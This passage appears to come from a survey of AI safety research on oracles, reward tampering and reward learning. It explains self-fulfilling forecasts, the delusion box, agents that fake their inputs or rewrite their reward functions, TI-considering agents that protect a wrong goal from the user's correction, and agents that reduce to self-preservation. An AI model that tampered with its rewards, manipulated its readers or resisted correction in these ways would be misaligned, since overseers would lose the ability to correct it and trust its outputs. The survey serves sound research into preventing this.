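The oracle gets no reward for a read answer in that episode, but the answer can affect later episodes. If the oracle's forecast of bankruptcy causes the company to collapse, next quarter's question about its share price will be easy to answer. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many episodes would therefore have a reason to make that forecast, even though it gets no reward for the forecast itself.

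Shutting the oracle down after each answer removes this motive only if the oracle cares about nothing beyond the current episode. One commenter on Dai's post replied that most learning algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward within each episode. Others gave exceptions, such as an algorithm that keeps a model unchanged when it succeeds and randomises its parameters when it fails. A model that arranges easy questions for its successors will survive longer, even though each test covers only one episode. Methods that train a population of models and keep the best over many episodes can have the same effect.

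Participants disagreed about whether gradient descent could produce such a system by accident. Dai thought gradient descent would keep reducing any concern for later episodes, because giving up accuracy now to get easier questions later raises the current loss. Another commenter replied that an agent trained in the real world, where one episode runs into the next, may naturally plan past an episode boundary that exists only in the training code. Dai's argument seems stronger for a system that gives one answer per episode, as this one does, than for agents that already plan over many steps.

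### More than one oracle

Hiding one oracle's answer is not enough if people can consult another. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators never to put the same question to a second oracle after leaving the first one's answer unread. The first oracle would then be predicting the outcome in a world where people had read the second oracle's answer, which could influence that outcome.

Operators can follow this rule within one organisation, but a commenter on Dai's post pointed out that many organisations might run counterfactual oracles independently. When one hides its oracle's answer, the others' answers are still public. Dai found the worry plausible but asked for a specific example.

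The 26 companies can supply one. Suppose two firms each run an oracle with a 1% chance of an unread episode, using separate random draws, and both ask about the company that would make 6. When the first firm's answer is unread, the other firm's forecast b is nearly always public, so the profit is 4.2 + 0.6b. The first oracle learns to predict this higher figure, and the second likewise learns to predict the profit that results from the first's forecast. If both start at 6, their forecasts climb to about 10.4, close to the self-fulfilling figure of 10.5. Each oracle has learned to predict accurately in a market changed by the other's forecasts, though neither gained anything by influencing the market.

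A shared draw that hides both answers at the same time would bring both forecasts back to 6. Competing firms would have to agree on it and include every influential forecaster in the market.

### Questions without a usable outcome

Scoring an unread answer requires an outcome that would exist even if nobody had read it. Share prices are one such outcome. "Will this medical treatment work?" can be scored only if somebody tries the treatment during unread episodes, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note. Advice is even harder to score, because nobody can act on a plan they haven't read, so it has no result. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the example of asking for the best climate policy for the next 100 years. Even if people followed the advice, they would have to wait a century to reward the system, and bad advice would do enormous damage in the meantime.

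Counterfactual oversight partly solves this problem, because the scorer can use a person's verdict where no outcome is available. A panel of doctors could assess the treatment without seeing the oracle's answer, and the oracle would earn reward for predicting their assessment. The oracle's answers would then be only as good as the panel's judgment. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues also describe debate, in which two systems argue and a person decides which one wins. Debate can handle questions like the climate one, but it loses the protection of hiding the answers, because the judge has to read what the systems write.

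Even where this scoring works, the operators lose an answer in every unread episode and can't replace it by asking again. A firm that asks 10,000 questions a year and hides 1% of the answers loses 100 answers and gets 100 training examples. Hiding fewer answers makes learning slower. The oracle can answer several questions in one episode, with the scores added together, so that each unread episode produces more data. Christiano expects capable predictors to need few direct examples, because they can draw on other knowledge about people. Dai warns that when conditions change, an oracle that relies on current machine-learning methods may perform very badly until it adjusts.

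### Rare questions with high stakes

Suppose a bad answer would be disastrous for one question in 100,000. If only unread episodes are scored, and 1% of episodes are unread, such a question is scored about once in ten million episodes. A system that answers these questions terribly and ordinary ones well would almost certainly have no bad scores on record.

Christiano's guarantee does not rule this out. Random selection ensures that the failure rate is the same in read and unread episodes, but a small sample can't show that a low rate is zero. A system that fails in 0.3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 unread episodes without a failure. If 1% of episodes are unread, those 1,000 would be accompanied by about 99,000 read episodes, with roughly 300 failures that people might act on.

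The rarity of unread answers makes no difference to an oracle that understands its reward and maximises it, because any answer might go unread, so the honest answer is always best. The objection applies to systems whose behaviour depends on their training examples, which includes every system developers know how to build.

Operators could leave the answers to dangerous questions unread more often. The derivation still works if the chance of an unread episode depends on the question, as long as it doesn't depend on the answer. But operators would have to recognise these questions in advance, and they would lose more of the answers they most need. If they left half the answers about epidemics unread, for example, they could miss a warning of one. Rehearsing with invented emergencies avoids that loss but gives up the guarantee, because the system may notice a difference between rehearsals and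 real emergencies.

### Limiting what the oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of permitted ones. In the extreme case, it can say only yes or no, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. Designers who want longer answers have to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and keep every answer shorter than that.

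This design can answer some questions that the counterfactual oracle can't. For example, a funder might want to know which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. The funder could fund the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, and later reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The funder can judge "better" entirely subjectively.

Short answers can still be self-fulfilling. In the bankruptcy example, a "yes" to the question "Will this company fail?" is enough to frighten the lenders. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. They also warn against splitting a long answer between oracles. Suppose 5 bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10. If two oracles give 5 bits each, the two halves might combine into a dangerous message,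 unless somebody can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

### Hiding the answer only in a model

Holtman's version doesn't discard any answers. The oracle uses one model to learn how the world works and another, which Holtman calls the planning world, to choose its answer. In the planning world, people always see a blank screen. The oracle picks the answer that would score best as a prediction of that world, then displays it on a real screen.

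The difficulty moves to the learning system, which has to predict how people would behave if the screen were blank, even though it never is. Holtman sees the random unread episodes of the 2017 design as experiments that provide this information. As a substitute, he suggests using records from times when people received answers to unrelated questions. For example, if the oracle spent last week forecasting rainfall, the lenders' behaviour that week shows what they do without a forecast of bankruptcy. This should work unless people usually ask about bankruptcy when something has already gone wrong. Holtman also repeats the warning about a second oracle, which the people in the model may consult when they see the blank screen.

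### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

A more recent proposal is to train AI without rewarding it for real-world outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would help with research and act as a guardrail around AI agents. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the safety argument for its central part, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true.

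The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data to match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from a broad prior and that data. Before training, another process labels most text as something a particular source said, so that the Predictor treats a claim as evidence to explain and does not learn to imitate the speaker. Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means it may not reward or select a Predictor because of the effects of its published answers. This rules out choosing between forecasters by how well their published forecasts turned out. *AI Safety* (2026) names this requirement as a difference from current frontier models. Later training runs may include outcomes that follow publication, but only as ordinary observations.

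The counterfactual oracle can only describe a world in which nobody reads its answer. The Predictor can also estimate what would happen if people read a particular answer. Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an intervention, written do(publish q), and look for a fixed point:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate for the event y in context x. For the company that would make 6, the same reasoning gives the forecast of 10.5. In the first bankruptcy example, both 10% and 98% satisfy the equation. Separate code, called the scaffold, chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. If the rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm, the scaffold would publish 10%.

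No forecast satisfies the equation in the rescue example, so the scaffold may publish the one that comes closest. If it measured closeness by simple distance, it would choose a figure just under 50%. Nobody would raise the alarm, and the company would probably fail. The counterfactual oracle's "wrong" forecast of 80% would have saved the company. The scaffold would need a rule that counts the bankruptcy as a harm and puts preventing it ahead of consistency.

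The scaffold can also withhold answers. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much publishing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with publishing nothing, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. The same check can apply to actions, such as an AI agent's proposal to install a software patch. The complete system therefore takes consequences into account, but it does so in code that people can inspect.

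We don't yet know whether training would produce a disinterested Predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training pushes the Predictor towards those errors. The proof is short once we assume that C is bounded, so the result depends mostly on these arguments, which the paper does not test by experiment. Bengio and colleagues suggest that someone could refute them by searching among Predictors with similar loss and finding many dangerous ones. They also leave parts of the design unbuilt, including the process that labels the data.

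The formal version of consequence-invariance has gaps too. It requires the Predictor to treat futures alike if they are mirror images of each other under the prior. In one example from the paper, a forecast influences whether a number moves up or down. The condition rules out a Predictor that steers the number towards 5 from both sides, but allows one that steers it towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The guarantee also covers only a single Predictor. If two firms publish forecasts about the same company, each firm's forecast changes the outcome the other is trying to predict. Bengio and colleagues leave that case to future work.

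## Which objectives give an agent a reason to tamper?

The counterfactual oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers, because its reward depends only on what happens when nobody reads its answer. Designers can apply the same idea to agents that act over many steps, by choosing an objective on which the agent can't score higher by tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare several such objectives. For each one, they use a kind of graph called a causal influence diagram to work out which parts of the world the agent could benefit from changing.

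### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. A square node is a decision by the agent, a diamond-shaped node is a reward, and a round node is anything else that can vary, such as the weather or a user's mood. An arrow from X to a round or diamond-shaped node means that X may directly affect that node. An arrow from X to a decision, usually dotted, means that the agent knows X when it decides. The arrows can't form a loop, so a quantity that changes over time needs a separate node for each time step.

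Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks:

posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to get clicks by showing posts that suit the user. But it can also get clicks by polarising the user, which makes their clicks easier to predict.

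An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. So influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path (a route that follows the arrows) from a decision to a reward. The user's opinions lie on such a path, between the posts and the clicks. The user's age may also affect the clicks, but the system can't change it, so no directed path leads from the posts to the user's age.

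This criterion is narrower than the intervention incentive in the stock-price example, which covers anything the agent would benefit from controlling, even if it has no way to do so. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe a system that recommends a daily calorie intake after seeing the user's step count. Its advice would improve if the step count were more accurate, so the system can have an intervention incentive on the count. But the count is already fixed when the system gives its advice, so influencing the count can't be an instrumental goal.

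A second rule is that if every directed path from a node to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that node is to learn more from it. For example, a robot that wipes its lens changes the picture from its camera. If only the robot uses that picture, wiping the lens can increase reward only by helping the robot choose better actions.

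A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another, not whether it does or how much. If no directed path runs from a decision through X to a reward, no agent can raise its reward by influencing X, however capable it is. If there is such a path, Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that at least one model with the same graph contains an incentive to influence X. Other models with that graph may not, for example if users click equally often whatever their opinions are.

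An incentive in this sense also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) links intention to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from controlling something. An agent can therefore have an incentive to change a reward program even if it has no concept of one.

### Three plans on the same grid

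In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, two floor tiles hold the value of each diamond and each rock, and another tile is for the user. The values start out wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects them to −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. The shortest way to the objects crosses this tile, but the agent can walk around it. The designers assume that the agent won't avoid the user or step on the value tiles.

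To keep the sums small, suppose the grid contains one diamond and one rock. The agent then has three plans worth comparing, with these rewards per step once the objects are in place:

| Plan | Value of a diamond | Value of a rock | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user, leave the value tiles alone | −1 | +1 | rock | 1 | −1 |
| Cross the user's tile, leave the value tiles alone | +1 | −1 | diamond | 1 | 1 |
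| Avoid the user, step once on the diamond's value tile | +1 | +1 | diamond and rock | 2 | 0 |

An ordinary reward maximiser chooses the third plan. It could also cross the user's tile and then flip the value of rocks back to +1, so meeting the user does not stop it.

The detour takes time, so tampering yields more reward only if the episode is long enough. Suppose the second plan earns 1 per step after the first 5 steps, and the third earns 2 per step after the first 12. In an episode of m steps, the totals are m − 5 and 2(m − 12), so tampering yields more if the episode lasts more than 19 steps. A designer who tests only shorter episodes would not see the agent tamper.

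In the diagram, the action A₁ affects both the next state S₂, which includes the positions of the objects, and the next reward parameters Θ₂, which are the two values. Both of these affect the reward R₂:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The first path is the task the designers intended. The second shows that an ordinary agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, and the table shows that it does on this grid. An agent won't have this goal if, for example, its reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

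### Scoring the future with today's reward function

One way to remove the second path is to change which reward function the agent uses when it plans. At time k, an ordinary agent tries to maximise

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

so each future state counts according to the reward function that will be in force at that time. Everitt and colleagues trace the alternative to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. They call it current-reward-function optimisation, and its objective is

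R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The only difference is that Θₖ, the current reward function, replaces all the later ones. The ordinary agent predicts the rewards it will receive, while the altered agent predicts future states and runs Θₖ on those predictions. It can't change Θₖ, which was fixed before it chose its action. If it sets both values to +1, the new values don't enter the sum.

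However, the agent's goal can now change from one step to the next. It might spend ten steps bringing in rocks, meet the user, and spend the next ten pushing the rocks back out. This is called time inconsistency, and the agent's behaviour depends on whether it takes this into account when planning.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering (TI stands for time inconsistency) if it takes into account that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is in force by then. In their grid example, such an agent starts with the wrong values, +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, and uses them to score every outcome. If it avoids both the user, who would correct these values, and the tiles that change them, it will later bring in the rock, which scores 1 per step. If it meets the user, it will later bring in the diamond, which scores −1. If it flips the diamond's value, it will later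 bring in both objects, which scores 0. It therefore chooses the first option and gathers rocks. It has no reason to inflate its reward, but it does have a reason to protect its wrong goal from correction.

The diagram for this agent treats the decision at each time step as belonging to a different agent, because each decision serves a different objective. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Koller and Milch introduced such multi-agent diagrams as a compact way to represent games. The path that gives the first agent a reason to protect its reward function is

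A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

where R₃ is the first agent's own score for the state at time 3. The reward function matters to the first agent only because it guides the second agent's action.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions would serve today's reward function. At the start, it expects to bring in the rock whether or not it meets the user, so it sees no reason to spend extra steps walking around them. It takes the short path across the user's tile, the user corrects the reward function, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on. The user can correct the agent because it wrongly predicted its own later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues take the idea from earlier work by Orseau and Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

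A TI-ignoring agent doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't seek it either. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks. It also doesn't protect a good reward function from accidents. Suppose the values were correct and another robot was about to change them by rolling over one of the tiles. A TI-considering agent would have a reason to stop the robot, but a TI-ignoring agent would not. Designers therefore have to decide whether they are more worried about accidental changes or about a goal they can't correct.

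Common learning algorithms may tend to be TI-considering or TI-ignoring by default. SARSA estimates an action's value from the actions the agent actually takes next, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants may be naturally TI-considering. Q-learning estimates the value as if the agent will always take the action that looks best, and may be naturally TI-ignoring.

The results rest on assumptions about missing arrows:

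- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it, because an agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. This fails if an agent can learn something useful from how the user reacts to a change. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never see its later reward functions.
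- Rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the reward parameters themselves. This would fail if, for example, today's function gave a bonus for having a particular function tomorrow.

Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. Under the first and third assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal for its reward function.

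### Learning what the user wants

Another approach, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, treats the user's updates as evidence about an intended reward function Θ* that the agent never sees. The agent starts with a probability for each possible Θ*, revises these by Bayes' rule as data arrives from the user, and chooses the actions with the highest expected intended reward. It can't tamper with Θ*, because in the causal model nothing it does affects Θ*.

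Suppose the agent on the grid thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, with a reward of +1 for the wanted kind and −1 for the other. Bringing in either object then has an expected reward of 0. Suppose the agent also expects the user's answer to be right 95% of the time. After hearing the answer, it can bring in the object the user named, for an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 per step, so it goes to the user as soon as possible. Flipping a value tile is useless because the agent knows that it caused the change, so it learns nothing from the new value about what the user wants.

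The agent values this trip only if its planning includes what it will learn on the way. Everitt and colleagues warn that computing today's best guess about Θ* and scoring every imagined future with it produces a TI-ignoring agent instead. On the grid, today's guess gives every object an expected reward of 0, so such an agent would see no value in the trip to the user.

The formal result needs assumptions like the earlier ones. The user's data must affect the world only through the agent, give the agent information only about the intended reward, and not enter the reward directly. The agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is then to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but an agent that wants to know more about a user's preferences might, for example, interrogate the user by force.

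Direct learning also depends heavily on the designers' model of how the user's data relates to the user's wishes. The agent can't learn this model from experience, because it never observes Θ* or the intended reward and so can't check its guesses. In one common model, people are more likely to choose an action the better it serves their goals. Data the agent has corrupted may not fit that pattern. If the model wrongly treated the value tiles as always giving the user's own words, an agent that stepped on a tile by accident would believe the result. A wrong model can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

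### The reward function that a safe policy would have produced

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a third approach with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change that function. If it is told to maximise whatever function will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise the function that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, it can still write its own, but doing so doesn't change which function it has been told to maximise.

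To apply this to the grid, designers choose a fixed policy that exerts little influence on the user, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent then maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θ̃ₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θ̃ₘ)

where S is the state the agent really brings about and Θ̃ is the reward function that would have been in force if the agent had followed the safe policy instead. An agent that knows how the user behaves can work out that the safe policy would have led to a value of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. It gathers diamonds, and nothing it does to the real tiles changes what counts as success.

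This agent doesn't need a model of how the user's data relates to their wishes, because it can observe reward functions and learn to predict them. It does need the user to follow the same stable rules in the real world and the imagined one. Under the same three assumptions as before, the only instrumental goal it can have for the real reward function is to make that function more informative about the imagined one.

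The drawback is that the agent may ignore corrections that only its real behaviour could have prompted. Suppose the user sees the agent scratch the floor while pushing the diamond, and changes the values to make it stop. The agent will keep scratching the floor, because it follows the values the user would have chosen under the safe policy. Under that policy the agent would have stood still, so the user would have seen no scratches and left the values unchanged.

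Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. An agent can learn its reward function by either of these methods while ignoring any future change to the learning method when it plans. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the method with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to prevent the replacement.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

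Armstrong and colleagues give a general account of what can go wrong when an agent learns its reward function while pursuing it. In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for, and the answer determines the child's reward function. The reward function for becoming a banker is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the one for becoming a doctor is harder to satisfy and gives a reward of 1.

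A learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions once the agent's history is complete. The history, h, is the full list of its actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the agent is only discovering facts about its environment. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η that gives the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h)

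where the sum runs over all environments. The agent's actions can change what it knows about μ, but not which reward function is right in a given μ.

A reward-learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. Otherwise, it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

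The child's beliefs about the parents determine which case applies:

- If the parents certainly agree, and both answers are equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because asking either one gives a 50% chance of each career. But it is influenceable. Consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". For the mother's answer to settle the matter, banker must be the right career in that world, and for the father's answer to settle it, doctor must be.
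- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent's reward function is to win with that colour. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being selected, so the swap doesn't rig the process. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

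A riggable process can even lead an agent to give up reward under every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then gives 10 − 1 = 9 points, while becoming a doctor gives only 1. Yet under either reward function, the child would have scored higher without the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way. Every riggable process leads to this behaviour under some relabelling of the reward functions.

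They also trained agents by Q-learning on a small grid with the father one square away, the mother two squares away, and money and a stethoscope as the two careers. Each move costs 0.1. An ordinary learner adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and splits its belief evenly if it asks neither. A counterfactual learner uses the answer it would have received from the safe policy of walking straight to the mother. The true reward therefore depends on the mother's answer:

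| What the agent knows about the parents | Ordinary learner's own estimate | Ordinary learner's true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

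In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because the banker's reward function becomes official only when it hears that answer. In the second, it asks neither parent, because both would say "doctor". It stays officially undecided, takes the money and credits itself with half of the banker's 10 points.

The mother's answer counts as correct because the safe policy asks her, so the comparison favours the counterfactual learner by construction. The experiment shows what an influenceable process can lead an agent to do, but not that a counterfactual process finds out what people want. If the designers had chosen a safe policy that asked the wrong parent, the counterfactual learner would have pursued the wrong career.

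Making a learning process uninfluenceable also conflicts with keeping people in charge. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. An uninfluenceable process has to be right in advance, including its definitions of "asking" and "parent". This is a good reason to prefer the combined design, which lets people replace the learning process.

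### The delusion box

All of these methods protect the rule that computes the reward. An agent can leave the rule alone and falsify its input instead, as the delivery robot did when it taped a picture over its lens. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a device they call a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent. At each step the agent sends the box a program d. The world produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

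o = d(oᵉ)

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would reprogram it.

A reward-seeking agent would set the reward in its observations to the maximum of 1. Suppose the agent gives probability P to the existence of the box, and would earn an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes the full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

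P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will switch to tampering once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 91%. Earning more honestly delays the switch but doesn't prevent it once the agent has explored enough to be nearly certain that the box exists.

An agent whose goal is to see certain observations would have the box show them. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would have the box output something predictable, much as the forecaster in the bankruptcy example gained by making an uncertain outcome nearly certain. A knowledge-seeking agent has less reason to use the box, because it gains most from observations it can't predict, and the output of a program it wrote itself can't teach it much about the outside world. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't use the box consistently. They give arguments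 for all these results but not full proofs.

A reward-seeking agent that uses the box can still be dangerous, because it needs to fake only its reward and can go on observing the rest of the world accurately. Ring and Orseau also consider a simplified case in which the environment can overwrite the agent's code. The box already supplies the maximum reward, so the only remaining threat to the agent is losing its code. An optimal reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

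Everitt and colleagues put a version of the box on the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent and its reward function now see only four nearby tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the lens. The agent can fill its view with fakes, walk to the goal area and collect the highest possible reward without moving a real diamond. The path in the diagram is

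A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

where O₂ is the observation and Θᴼ₂ describes how observations relate to the scene.

An agent that scores the future with today's reward function can still have a reason to fake its inputs. If today's function counts the diamonds in a picture, it will give a high score to a future full of fake ones. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine wouldn't stop an agent from using the delusion box either.

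### Rewards based on the whole history

A reward function computed from only the latest picture can't distinguish a fake diamond from a real one, but one computed from every action and observation so far can detect that the agent visited the tile that produces fakes.

In principle, basing reward on the agent's full history is enough. Suppose some policy without random choices reliably does the job. The history shows whether the agent has followed that policy, so the designers can give reward only as long as it has. In the version of the grid with fake diamonds, the agent would get reward only if it takes one step up, then one step right, and then stops.

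This proof has little practical use because designers who already know the right policy don't need a reward function to find it. A useful function would reward many good ways of doing the job but not faked ones, which is hard to achieve if designers haven't thought of every way to fake it. A record of the past also doesn't protect the reward function itself, because once the agent has replaced the function, the old one no longer determines its reward.

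### Rewards based on what the agent believes

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world rather than what it sees. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its lens knows that the picture isn't a real diamond. If the reward depends on how many real diamonds the agent believes are in the goal area, the picture adds no reward.

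Hibbard's agent first learns a model q of its environment. Its utility, the quantity it maximises, for a history h is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible course of hidden events, u_q is the utility if those events took place, and the sum runs over all such courses. The agent learns q from its actions as well as its observations. It can therefore predict that a certain action will replace what it sees with something it chose itself.

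In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three hidden on/off variables, s, r and v. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses r, which it can't observe directly. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and s follows a fixed rule with probability 99% and breaks it otherwise. The agent can observe s and v, or it can overwrite its view of them. If it observes s, it knows the next value of r for certain, but if it overwrites its view for one step, its next guess is right only 99% of the time, and its guesses get worse the longer it keeps overwriting. The agent keeps observing s because overwriting its view can't change r and only makes its guesses less accurate.

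The agent benefits from looking because of that 1% of randomness. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard also demonstrates the approach on two small examples and doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

The designers have to write the reward function before the agent has learned its model. If they specify "1 when John Smith is healthy", for example, the agent has to find something in its model that matches John Smith and his health. It will have no goal if it finds no match, or the wrong goal if it picks the wrong one. The model also has to be accurate, though *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading, like a person who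 may shoot themselves after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and colleagues identify a further problem that can arise when the agent's model changes. Suppose an agent stores its beliefs as two numbers. In today's model, (0.9, 0.1) means it is 90% sure the diamond is in the goal area. After retraining, the same belief might appear as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old encoding would then reward the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore have a reason to protect its model from retraining, but a TI-ignoring agent has no such reason if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

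Even then, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent could exploit it by forming beliefs that the function misreads. The observations must also contain enough information for the beliefs to track the task. On the grid they do, because the agent sees the real diamond before it adds any fakes. It can also clear its view later, because trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. A model that predicts future observations well therefore has to keep track of where the real diamond is.

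Under the assumptions already described, an agent that combines belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring planning has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or the function's input.

### What a tamper-proof objective leaves open

An agent with no reason to tamper will still pursue a badly chosen reward. If the user on the grid wants undamaged diamonds but the reward counts any diamond, every agent described here will push in cracked ones too. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice of a good reward function to other work. They also restrict their analysis to a single fixed task, so it doesn't cover users whose aims change.

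These designs also lack practical algorithms. Most of Everitt and colleagues' planning procedures begin with a loop over every possible policy, and all of them assume that the agent already has a model that predicts the consequences of its actions. With four possible moves and 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences of moves, and even more policies if the agent can react to what it sees. Real systems have to approximate, and an approximation may not keep the guarantee. For example, an agent that is supposed to run today's reward program on predicted states might save time by learning to predict the rewards it will receive, which would bring back the ordinary objective. Everitt and colleagues call for tests of practical versions in environments where tampering is possible.

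The results also assume that the agent maximises its stated objective. A neural network trained on that objective may learn to pursue something else, and it could then have an incentive that the diagram doesn't show.

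## Can feedback be collected so that tampering does not pay?

Most objectives that give an agent no reason to tamper lack practical algorithms. Designers can instead train an ordinary reward-maximising agent but change how it gets its feedback. If the delivery robot edits its scoring program, the inflated points arrive soon after the edit, so training reinforces the edit. Designers can try to break this connection between the edit and the points, for example by having a supervisor rate a different action from the one the robot took.

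### What corrupted rewards can't reveal

In their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels, Everitt and colleagues ask how well any agent can do when the rewards it observes may be wrong. In their model, the corrupt-reward decision process, all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know the intended rewards (which they call true rewards) or the corruption function that turns them into observed rewards.

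The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less intended reward an agent gets than an ideal agent that knows the environment completely. An agent's worst-case regret is its regret in whichever possible environment suits it least. Suppose that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that every intended reward function and every corruption function is possible. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem then holds for any policy π, any starting state and any number of steps:

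worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × (the highest worst-case regret of any policy)

So the best possible policy can at most halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

Suppose a house robot can stay in the kitchen or in the shower, and observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Both readings may be correct, or water in the sensor and a bug in the kitchen may have swapped them, so that the intended reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. The robot observes the same numbers in both cases, so it can't tell which is true by exploring further.

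If the robot spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 1 − f if the readings are correct and f if they are swapped. A robot that always stays in the shower has a worst case of 1. One that divides its time equally has a worst case of ½, which is the lowest possible. The general proof works the same way, by pairing every environment with another in which each intended reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to keep the observations the same.

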